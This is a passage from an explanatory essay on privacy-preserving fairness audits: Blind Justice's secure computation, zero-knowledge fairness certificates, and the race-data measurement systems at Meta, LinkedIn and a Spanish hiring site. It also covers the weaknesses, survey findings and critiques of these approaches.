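Blind Justice returns only a pass or a fail, which reveals much less per query. But a modeler could still learn the size of one covariance by submitting a model with a single non-zero weight and adjusting that weight until the result changed. At 16 attempts per feature and 0.8 seconds per attempt, testing all 51 features of the Adult dataset would take about 11 minutes. A regulator can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts. It should also be cautious about reporting the groups' exact acceptance rates, which would make the certificate more informative but allow the attack that Hamman and colleagues describe.

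A single certificate can also help an attacker. *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (2022) considers an adversary who can query a model and has a rough guess at the sensitive attributes in the model's training data. In experiments on three datasets, the guess became more accurate when it was adjusted to agree with the model's known level of fairness.

### Replies to the first objection

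Kilbertus and colleagues treat such attacks as a separate matter. They mention model extraction and inversion, in which someone uses a model's outputs to reconstruct the model or information about its training data, and say that modelers may need to consider these themselves. This is a reasonable answer to attacks by outsiders, but not to the objection from Jagielski and colleagues, whose attacker is the modeler.

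The variant in which applicants split all their data into shares is a better reply, though it takes about twice as much computation. Without the features and labels, the modeler cannot calculate the gradient in the derivation above. But a lender normally already has its own customers' incomes and repayment records, so the variant helps mainly when the training data come from elsewhere.

The two techniques can also work together, since MPC protects the data during the computation and differential privacy limits what the result reveals. Jagielski and colleagues say that a regulator could run their algorithms under MPC. Blind Justice seems well suited to the combination because its training uses the race data only to calculate $A$. If the parties added noise to $A$ once, inside the joint computation, later uses of the noisy $A$ would cause no further privacy loss.

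A rough calculation suggests that this would work for Adult but not for German. If the parties cap each standardised feature at three standard deviations from its mean, one person's entry can change Adult's 51 covariances by at most about $51\times3/16{,}384\approx0.009$ in total. With $\epsilon$ at 1, the standard method adds noise of about that size to each covariance. A correlation of 0.1 between race and a feature gives a covariance of up to 0.05, which would still be detectable. For German, with 24 features and 512 people, the noise would be about 0.14, too large to detect such a covariance. The objection is therefore serious for the protocol as published, but the problem looks fixable for large datasets.

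### Who has to be honest

The second objection is that the certificate can prove too little. Blind Justice assumes that the modeler is semi-honest, which is a strong assumption because a modeler's possible dishonesty is one reason for having a regulator. In fair training, the modeler supplies the features and labels, and the regulator cannot read them. A dishonest modeler could shuffle its records so that each applicant's race was paired with someone else's finances. The covariances would then be close to zero, the limit would rarely affect training, and the regulator would certify an ordinary model as fair.

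MPC protocols that detect cheating during the computation would not solve this problem, because the modeler would follow every step and lie only about its input. To prevent it, applicants would have to sign or otherwise fix their own data in advance. Certifying an existing model is safer in this respect, because applicants send their features and labels straight to the regulator. Both tasks still depend on applicants reporting their race truthfully and on the modeler and regulator not pooling their shares.

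Even if everyone is honest, the certificate covers only a stand-in for the p%-rule and only one set of applicants. A modeler can satisfy the stand-in by shrinking the model's weights. In *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues argue that certificates based on a fixed dataset cannot guarantee fairness once the customers change or the company misbehaves. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found that certificates based on data the company knew in advance may not carry over to fresh data, though they did not assess Blind Justice.

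### Zero-knowledge certificates

Later researchers have tried to remove the need to trust the company by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The company first publishes a commitment, a short string that hides its model but prevents the company from substituting another one later. If the statement is false, the company has almost no chance of producing a proof that passes.

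*Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to decision trees. Adrian Weller worked on both that paper and *Blind Justice*. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) applied it to very small neural networks, and *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) to any model that gives each customer a score. *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) produced a proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

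| System | What it establishes | Against whom | Who holds the sensitive attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind Justice | The model keeps within a covariance limit on one dataset | Parties that follow the protocol, do not collude, but try to learn the data | Only the applicants; the modeler and regulator have shares |
| Confidential-PROFITT | A decision tree is a valid and fair result on the company's training data | A company that lies to its auditor | The company |
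| FairProof | Within a stated distance of one customer's other features, the decision is the same whatever her sensitive attributes | A company that lies to its customer | The customer, and the company if its model uses them |
| OATH | The model is fair on test data, the company used it for nearly all real decisions, and those decisions were fair | A company that lies to its auditor, if nobody colludes and customers are truthful | The company |
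| FairZK | The gap between the groups' average predictions is below a calculated bound | A company that lies to the public | A statistical agency, or a third party with a suitable dataset |

A company can prove facts in zero knowledge only about data it has. Confidential-PROFITT and OATH therefore require the company to collect the race data that Blind Justice was designed to keep from it. The auditor never sees this data, but applicants who distrust the company gain no privacy from it.

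Confidential-PROFITT limits how much each split in a decision tree can depend on the sensitive attributes, and in its experiments each certificate took less than two minutes. According to the survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), Confidential-PROFITT saves time by proving that the finished tree is valid and fair, without proving each step of the training. Franzese and colleagues object that a dishonest company could construct an easy dataset on which its tree looks fair.

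OATH deals with this by checking the company's real decisions. Each customer sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of her data and the answer she received, so the company cannot alter its records undetected before the audit. Blind Justice could use a similar mechanism against shuffled records. OATH's auditor checks only a random sample of the answers, about 7,600 out of a million according to Zhang and colleagues, and customers wait about a quarter of a second. But OATH makes a model fair by setting a different cut-off score for each group, so the lender would have to use race in every decision, which Blind Justice rules out as disparate treatment.

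FairProof needs no data about groups, because it tries every possible value of the customer's sensitive attributes and measures how far her other features could move before the decision changed. On the German dataset, this took an average of 1.17 minutes per person. FairProof tests for disparate treatment. If a model doesn't take race as an input, changing the customer's race makes no difference, and the certificate shows only how close she is to the line between acceptance and refusal. A model that discriminates through postcodes could therefore still get a good certificate.

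FairZK comes closest to Blind Justice in keeping the company away from individual race data. It uses the model's weights together with two kinds of statistics for each feature, the difference $\delta$ between the two groups' averages and the largest distance $\Delta$ of anyone from their own group's average. For logistic regression with weights $w$, the bound on the gap is

$$\tfrac14\,|w^\top\delta|+\tfrac12\,|w|^\top\Delta .$$

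The first term is the covariance limit from Blind Justice on a different scale, since the covariance between a yes-or-no attribute and a feature is proportional to the difference in group averages. The second term accounts for variation within each group, and it can exceed 1, the largest possible gap between two average probabilities. For example, with ten features, weights of 0.1 and a largest distance of 3, it is 1.5. Zhang and colleagues report that the bound still tracks measured fairness closely, so it may be more useful for comparing models than for certifying a particular gap.

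Both terms also shrink in proportion to the weights, so the loophole in Blind Justice's covariance test exists here too, even though the proof itself is secure against a dishonest company.

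## What has been built since, and whether people would take part

Meta and LinkedIn have each built a system that compares how its products treat people of different races while limiting what staff can learn about any one person. European researchers have designed a third system, for hiring. All three only measure, and none trains a fair model under encryption, lets a person challenge a decision, or involves a regulator in the computation. The European researchers cite *Blind Justice*, but LinkedIn's do not and Meta's announcements do not mention it, so the resemblance may come from working on the same problem.

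### Meta's survey of Instagram users

On 28 July 2022, Instagram began inviting a random selection of its American users to state their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. Meta's vice president for civil rights, Roy Austin, had set out the plan eight months earlier, after an outside audit of the company's civil rights record. In *Race Data Measurement and Meta's Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products* (Austin, 2021), he wrote that the company could not address what it could not measure.

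According to Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* (2022), a user who clicks on the invitation is sent to an outside survey company with a new random number. The survey company sees her answer but not her account, while Meta knows which account has which number but doesn't see the answer. The survey company splits the answer into additive shares, distributes them and deletes the original within 30 days. Instagram (2022) names the survey company as YouGov and the organizations holding the shares as Northeastern University, Texas Southern University, the University of Central Florida and Oasis Labs, a technology firm that helped design the system.

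To compare groups, Meta calculates a figure for each respondent, such as a model's score, encrypts it and uploads it under the random number. It also specifies a group. The share-holders jointly total that group's figures, add noise for differential privacy and return an encrypted result that only Meta can open. Meta suggested using this to check whether posts by people of some races reach more users than posts by people of other races, or whether a model works equally well for each group.

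Without the noise, Meta could single out one user by uploading a 1 for her and a 0 for everyone else, much as the developers could in the study by Hamman and colleagues. Noise of about ten in either direction would hide the answer, but not if Meta uploaded a million instead of a 1. That is probably why the system also uses zero-knowledge range proofs, which show that an encrypted number lies within set limits. Oasis Labs' *Privacy-Preserving AI* includes them in its list of techniques.

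Applicants in *Blind Justice* split their own entries, but Instagram users give readable answers to YouGov, which holds them for up to 30 days. During that time, YouGov and Meta could together work out each respondent's race. Meta also answers to no regulator. A committee of its own staff approves each analysis, and only Meta learns the results.

Meta said it hoped to extend the method to its other platforms, but it does not appear to have done so, repeated the survey or published any findings. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Meta's Civil Rights Progress*, listed the company's achievements since 2021 without mentioning the survey. He left the company in January 2025, in the same week that Mark Zuckerberg closed Meta's fact-checking programme, according to Axios (2025). Meta may have used the totals internally, but outsiders have no way of knowing.

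### LinkedIn's two teams

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is in regular use. Both parties to the computation are teams inside LinkedIn. The responsible-AI team handles information about race, and a product team has the scores and outcomes of the model under test. Each team keeps its own data and sends the other only encrypted versions, so they do not use secret shares.

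About 6 percent of LinkedIn's American members have told the company their race. For the others, the responsible-AI team estimates it from surname $s$ and location $g$, using census tables that cover six racial and ethnic categories:

$$P(r\mid s,g)=\frac{P(r\mid s)\,P(g\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}P(r'\mid s)\,P(g\mid r')}.$$

Suppose that 60 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 40 percent are white, and that Black Americans are three times as likely as white Americans to live in a certain ZIP code. A member with that surname and ZIP code is then $1.8/(1.8+0.4)$, or 82 percent, likely to be Black. LinkedIn does not assign her to either group. She counts as 0.82 of a Black member and 0.18 of a white one, and the average result for group $j$ is

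$$\mu_j=\frac{\sum_i P_{ij}\,v_i}{\sum_i P_{ij}},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that member $i$ belongs to the group and $v_i$ is her result, such as the quality of the recommendations she received.

The teams match their records by encrypted member ID and then delete the IDs. The responsible-AI team then has race probabilities without names, each paired with a result that only the product team can decrypt. The encryption is additively homomorphic, so someone without the key can still add the encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones. The responsible-AI team uses this to calculate the two sums in the formula, multiplies both by the same random number and sends them to the product team. The product team decrypts them and divides one by the other. The random number cancels out, so the product team learns the group's average but neither sum.

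LinkedIn also protects the members who reported their race by randomly changing about 5 percent of their entries before each run. This gives differential privacy with an $\epsilon$ of 4.5, which would still let someone go from 50 percent to 99 percent certain of a member's race. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that this protection is weak on its own and rely mainly on the encryption and deleting the data after each run.

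They report results for two ranking systems. The first ranks members. They compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members, taken together, with everyone else, and found no significant sign that the system ranked either set too low in the top six positions. The second recommends items to members, and the quality of its recommendations did not differ significantly among the six groups.

These results are weaker evidence of fairness than they appear, because uncertain estimates of race shrink the gaps LinkedIn measures. Suppose half the members have a 70 percent chance of being Black and the other half a 30 percent chance, and that these estimates are right on average. If a system serves 40 percent of Black members well and 60 percent of the others, the formula gives 48.4 and 51.6 percent, which shrinks a 20-point gap to about 3 points. LinkedIn also counts a gap as significant only if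 the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap. This rule makes a real disparity easier to miss, because intervals can overlap even when a direct test of the difference would find it significant.

### A protocol for monitoring hiring

In Europe, the AI Act will require providers of hiring systems to keep monitoring them after release. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) wrote *Co-designing for Compliance* before the Omnibus became law. They interpret both the Act's original permission to process sensitive data and the Omnibus proposal as covering only the data used to train, validate and test a system. That would leave consent as the legal basis for monitoring, and consent is as difficult for an employer to obtain as for a lender.

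In their protocol, therefore, an independent third party, such as a research centre or non-profit organisation, asks candidates for the data after they have learned whether they got the job. The third party splits each answer into two shares, sends one to the employer, keeps the other and deletes the original. For candidates who decline, it splits a dummy value instead, so that the employer cannot tell who took part. The employer and the third party can then jointly calculate each group's share of the applicants, its prominence in the rankings and its hiring rate, including for combined groups such as older women. The protocol assumes, as *Blind Justice* does, that both parties follow the rules and do not collude, but it lets the third party briefly see every answer, which *Blind Justice* does not.

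InfoJobs, a Spanish recruitment site whose staff helped design the protocol, tried it on almost 1.8 million applications from the first half of 2024. The run took 46 minutes, so the method is fast enough for routine monitoring. But the trial did not test the privacy arrangements, because InfoJobs acted as the third party itself and used only age and gender, which candidates had already given the site.

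He and colleagues prefer MPC to differential privacy because noise would distort results for small groups, but exact results allow the kind of attack Hamman and colleagues described. The InfoJobs dashboard supports daily monitoring of individual job offers. In one example, women make up 39.39 percent of the applicants for a job, which would fit 13 out of 33. If one more person applies and the figure rises to 41.18 percent, or 14 out of 34, the employer knows that the new applicant is a woman. He and colleagues recommend minimum sample sizes for statistical reasons, but these would not prevent this.

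Here is how the three systems compare with the 2018 design:

| System | Who holds the sensitive data | What the parties compute | Regulator takes part | Fair training | Decision verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind Justice | Modeler and regulator, one share each | A fairness test, a trained model or a single prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Three universities and Oasis Labs, in shares | Noisy totals for each group | No | No | No |
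| LinkedIn | Responsible-AI team, as probabilities | Average results for each group | No | No | No |
| Hiring protocol | Employer and third party, one share each | Exact fairness measures for each group | No, but it can oversee the process | No | No |

Voluntary data can also be misleading. Suppose an employer hires 40 of 200 minority applicants (20 percent) and 240 of 800 others (30 percent). Among minority applicants, 30 of the 40 who were hired disclose their ethnicity, but only 40 of the 160 who were rejected do. Among the others, half disclose whatever the outcome. The measured hiring rates are then 30 out of 70 (43 percent) for minority applicants and 120 out of 400 (30 percent) for the others, so the employer appears to favour minority applicants even though it hires them at a lower rate.

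Asking candidates after the decision makes their consent freer, but the decision may then influence who answers. Nobody yet knows how strong this effect is, according to He and colleagues. If willingness to answer depends only on things the employer already knows, such as education, the parties can correct for it by giving some answers more weight. If it depends on ethnicity itself, the parties cannot work out the size of the error from the data alone, and collecting more answers of the same kind will not help. They could instead report the full range of results consistent with the missing answers, though He and colleagues warn that this range may be too wide to act on.

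### What job seekers said and what they chose

Changyang He also led a survey on whether people would share their data under such a protocol, reported in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 833 job seekers in European countries and analysed 795 responses. They first explained MPC with pictures, and participants had to answer three questions correctly before continuing. Each participant then made five choices between two versions of a protocol, and could reject both. The versions differed in seven features, including payment, the type of data and the place of storage. Afterwards, participants ranked the features by importance and rated the options for each.

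The rankings did not match the choices. The table gives the average weights of four of the seven features; all seven weights add up to 100 percent.

| Feature | Weight when ranked | Weight in choices |
|---|---|---|
| How the protocol protects privacy | 19.1% | 15.1% |
| What information it collects | 17.6% | 10.8% |
| What kind of fairness it aims at | 12.0% | 19.2% |
| Payment | 7.8% | 23.6% |

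People ranked payment low, but it influenced their choices more than anything else. This suggests that asking people what matters to them is a poor way to predict whether they will take part. It does not establish that people in general value money above privacy. The result depends partly on the amounts offered, which ranged from nothing to a $5 gift card, a large difference to people being paid €2 for a ten-minute survey. People who take surveys for money may also care more about payment than other job seekers do.

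On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave an average rating of 86 to a protocol that splits encrypted data between parties and 76 to one that only anonymises and encrypts it. They rated research centres at 77 as places to store the data, non-profit organisations at 73 and specialised companies at 57. They also preferred auditors and regulators to the developers of hiring systems to do the monitoring, by 74 to 64. This is encouraging for *Blind Justice*, although its regulator would also store a share of the data. Government was one of the storage options in the choice tasks, but He and colleagues report no rating for it.

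More surprisingly, people were more willing to share their data when the protocol asked for more of it. Protocols that collected only demographic data scored 67, while those that also collected hiring decisions and qualifications scored 75. Protocols that used the data both to develop and to evaluate hiring systems scored 79, compared with 72 for evaluation alone. He and colleagues suspect that people want their data to make a difference, but did not test this explanation. If they are right, fair training might attract more volunteers than certification, even though it reveals more. However, the purpose had little effect on people's choices, with a weight of only 5 percent.

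Non-white participants accepted basic privacy protection and companies' involvement more readily than white participants did. People who had faced discrimination when applying for jobs also gave less weight to the privacy mechanism in their choices. They may see more to gain from monitoring. The people most willing to accept weak safeguards may therefore also be those whom a leak would hurt most.

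All of these answers are about hypothetical protocols. About 6 percent of LinkedIn's American members have reported their race, which suggests that far fewer people may respond to a real request, though LinkedIn did not offer them payment or an independent third party.

### Who chooses what to measure

High participation would not show that such systems serve the people they measure. Murphy and Shrishak (2026), in *Protecting the 'Privacy' in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, argue that MPC and similar techniques reduce privacy to confidentiality. Murphy is a legal scholar at Maynooth University and Shrishak works for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. In their view, engineers end up protecting data when they should be protecting people's rights. A protocol can keep every input secret even if nobody should be running the computation, or if its results harm a whole group. Large-scale systems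 of this kind also need resources that few companies have. Murphy and Shrishak say a small number of companies control the necessary infrastructure, and cite a 2023 essay on online advertising by Michael Veale, who co-wrote *Blind Justice*.

Their two examples are projects that Apple and Google abandoned. Apple planned to check photos on users' devices against a database of known child abuse images without otherwise looking at them. The design met Apple's own definition of privacy, but critics pointed out that a government could use the same mechanism for surveillance. Google's Topics let advertisers target people by interests the browser inferred from the sites they visited. It reduced the need for tracking cookies but still predicted people's behaviour, and it would have strengthened Google's advantage over its rivals.

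The argument also applies to Meta and LinkedIn, although neither project was a fairness audit. Meta chose the groups, the measure and the time of each analysis. It found universities to hold the shares, but no one outside Meta could see the result or act on it, as the regulator can in *Blind Justice*. At LinkedIn, both teams answer to the same management, which could change the rules that keep them apart.

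Encryption also does nothing about the choice of categories. McKane Andrus and Sarah Villeneuve, in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), warn that collecting demographic data can misclassify individuals, misrepresent what it means to belong to a group, and take away a community's ability to decide what counts as unfair treatment. LinkedIn's six categories, for example, include none for people of Middle Eastern descent. The US government added one to its standard in 2024, and federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt it. Combining Black, Hispanic and Native American members made LinkedIn's test more sensitive to a disadvantage they all shared, but a system that favoured Hispanic members and held back Black members could have passed. Osoba and colleagues expect worse difficulties in Europe, where the relevant categories vary by country and may include religion, migration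 status or Roma descent.

Defenders of measurement reply that companies cannot correct disparities they cannot detect. Osoba and colleagues accept that a leak or misuse of race data would most harm the people it is supposed to help, but say that without the data important biases would remain "undetectable and unaddressed". When Meta announced its survey, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights welcomed it on similar grounds in *Meta’s Racial Identification Data Survey Holds Promise* (2022). Experts whom the Partnership on AI consulted for *Eyes Off My Data* also saw a need for demographic data, but said that collecting it securely was not enough to deal with algorithmic bias.

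This is a good answer to anyone who would rather not collect the data at all. Murphy and Shrishak are less opposed, and see an important role for these techniques within wider legal safeguards. Measurement alone does not resolve their complaint about control, because a company can find a disparity, keep it secret and leave it in place.

Meta has accepted outside scrutiny of its advertising. In June 2022 it agreed to change how it delivers housing, job and credit ads to settle a case with the US government, according to Axios' *Meta to study race of Instagram users* (2022). It then built a system to distribute housing ads more evenly across groups, using race estimates based on surnames and ZIP codes. An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checked Meta's sampling, race estimates and calculations. Meta accepted this arrangement under legal pressure, whereas it ran the Instagram survey voluntarily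 and on its own terms. Other American companies are less likely to face such pressure now that the Justice Department has abandoned disparate-impact enforcement.
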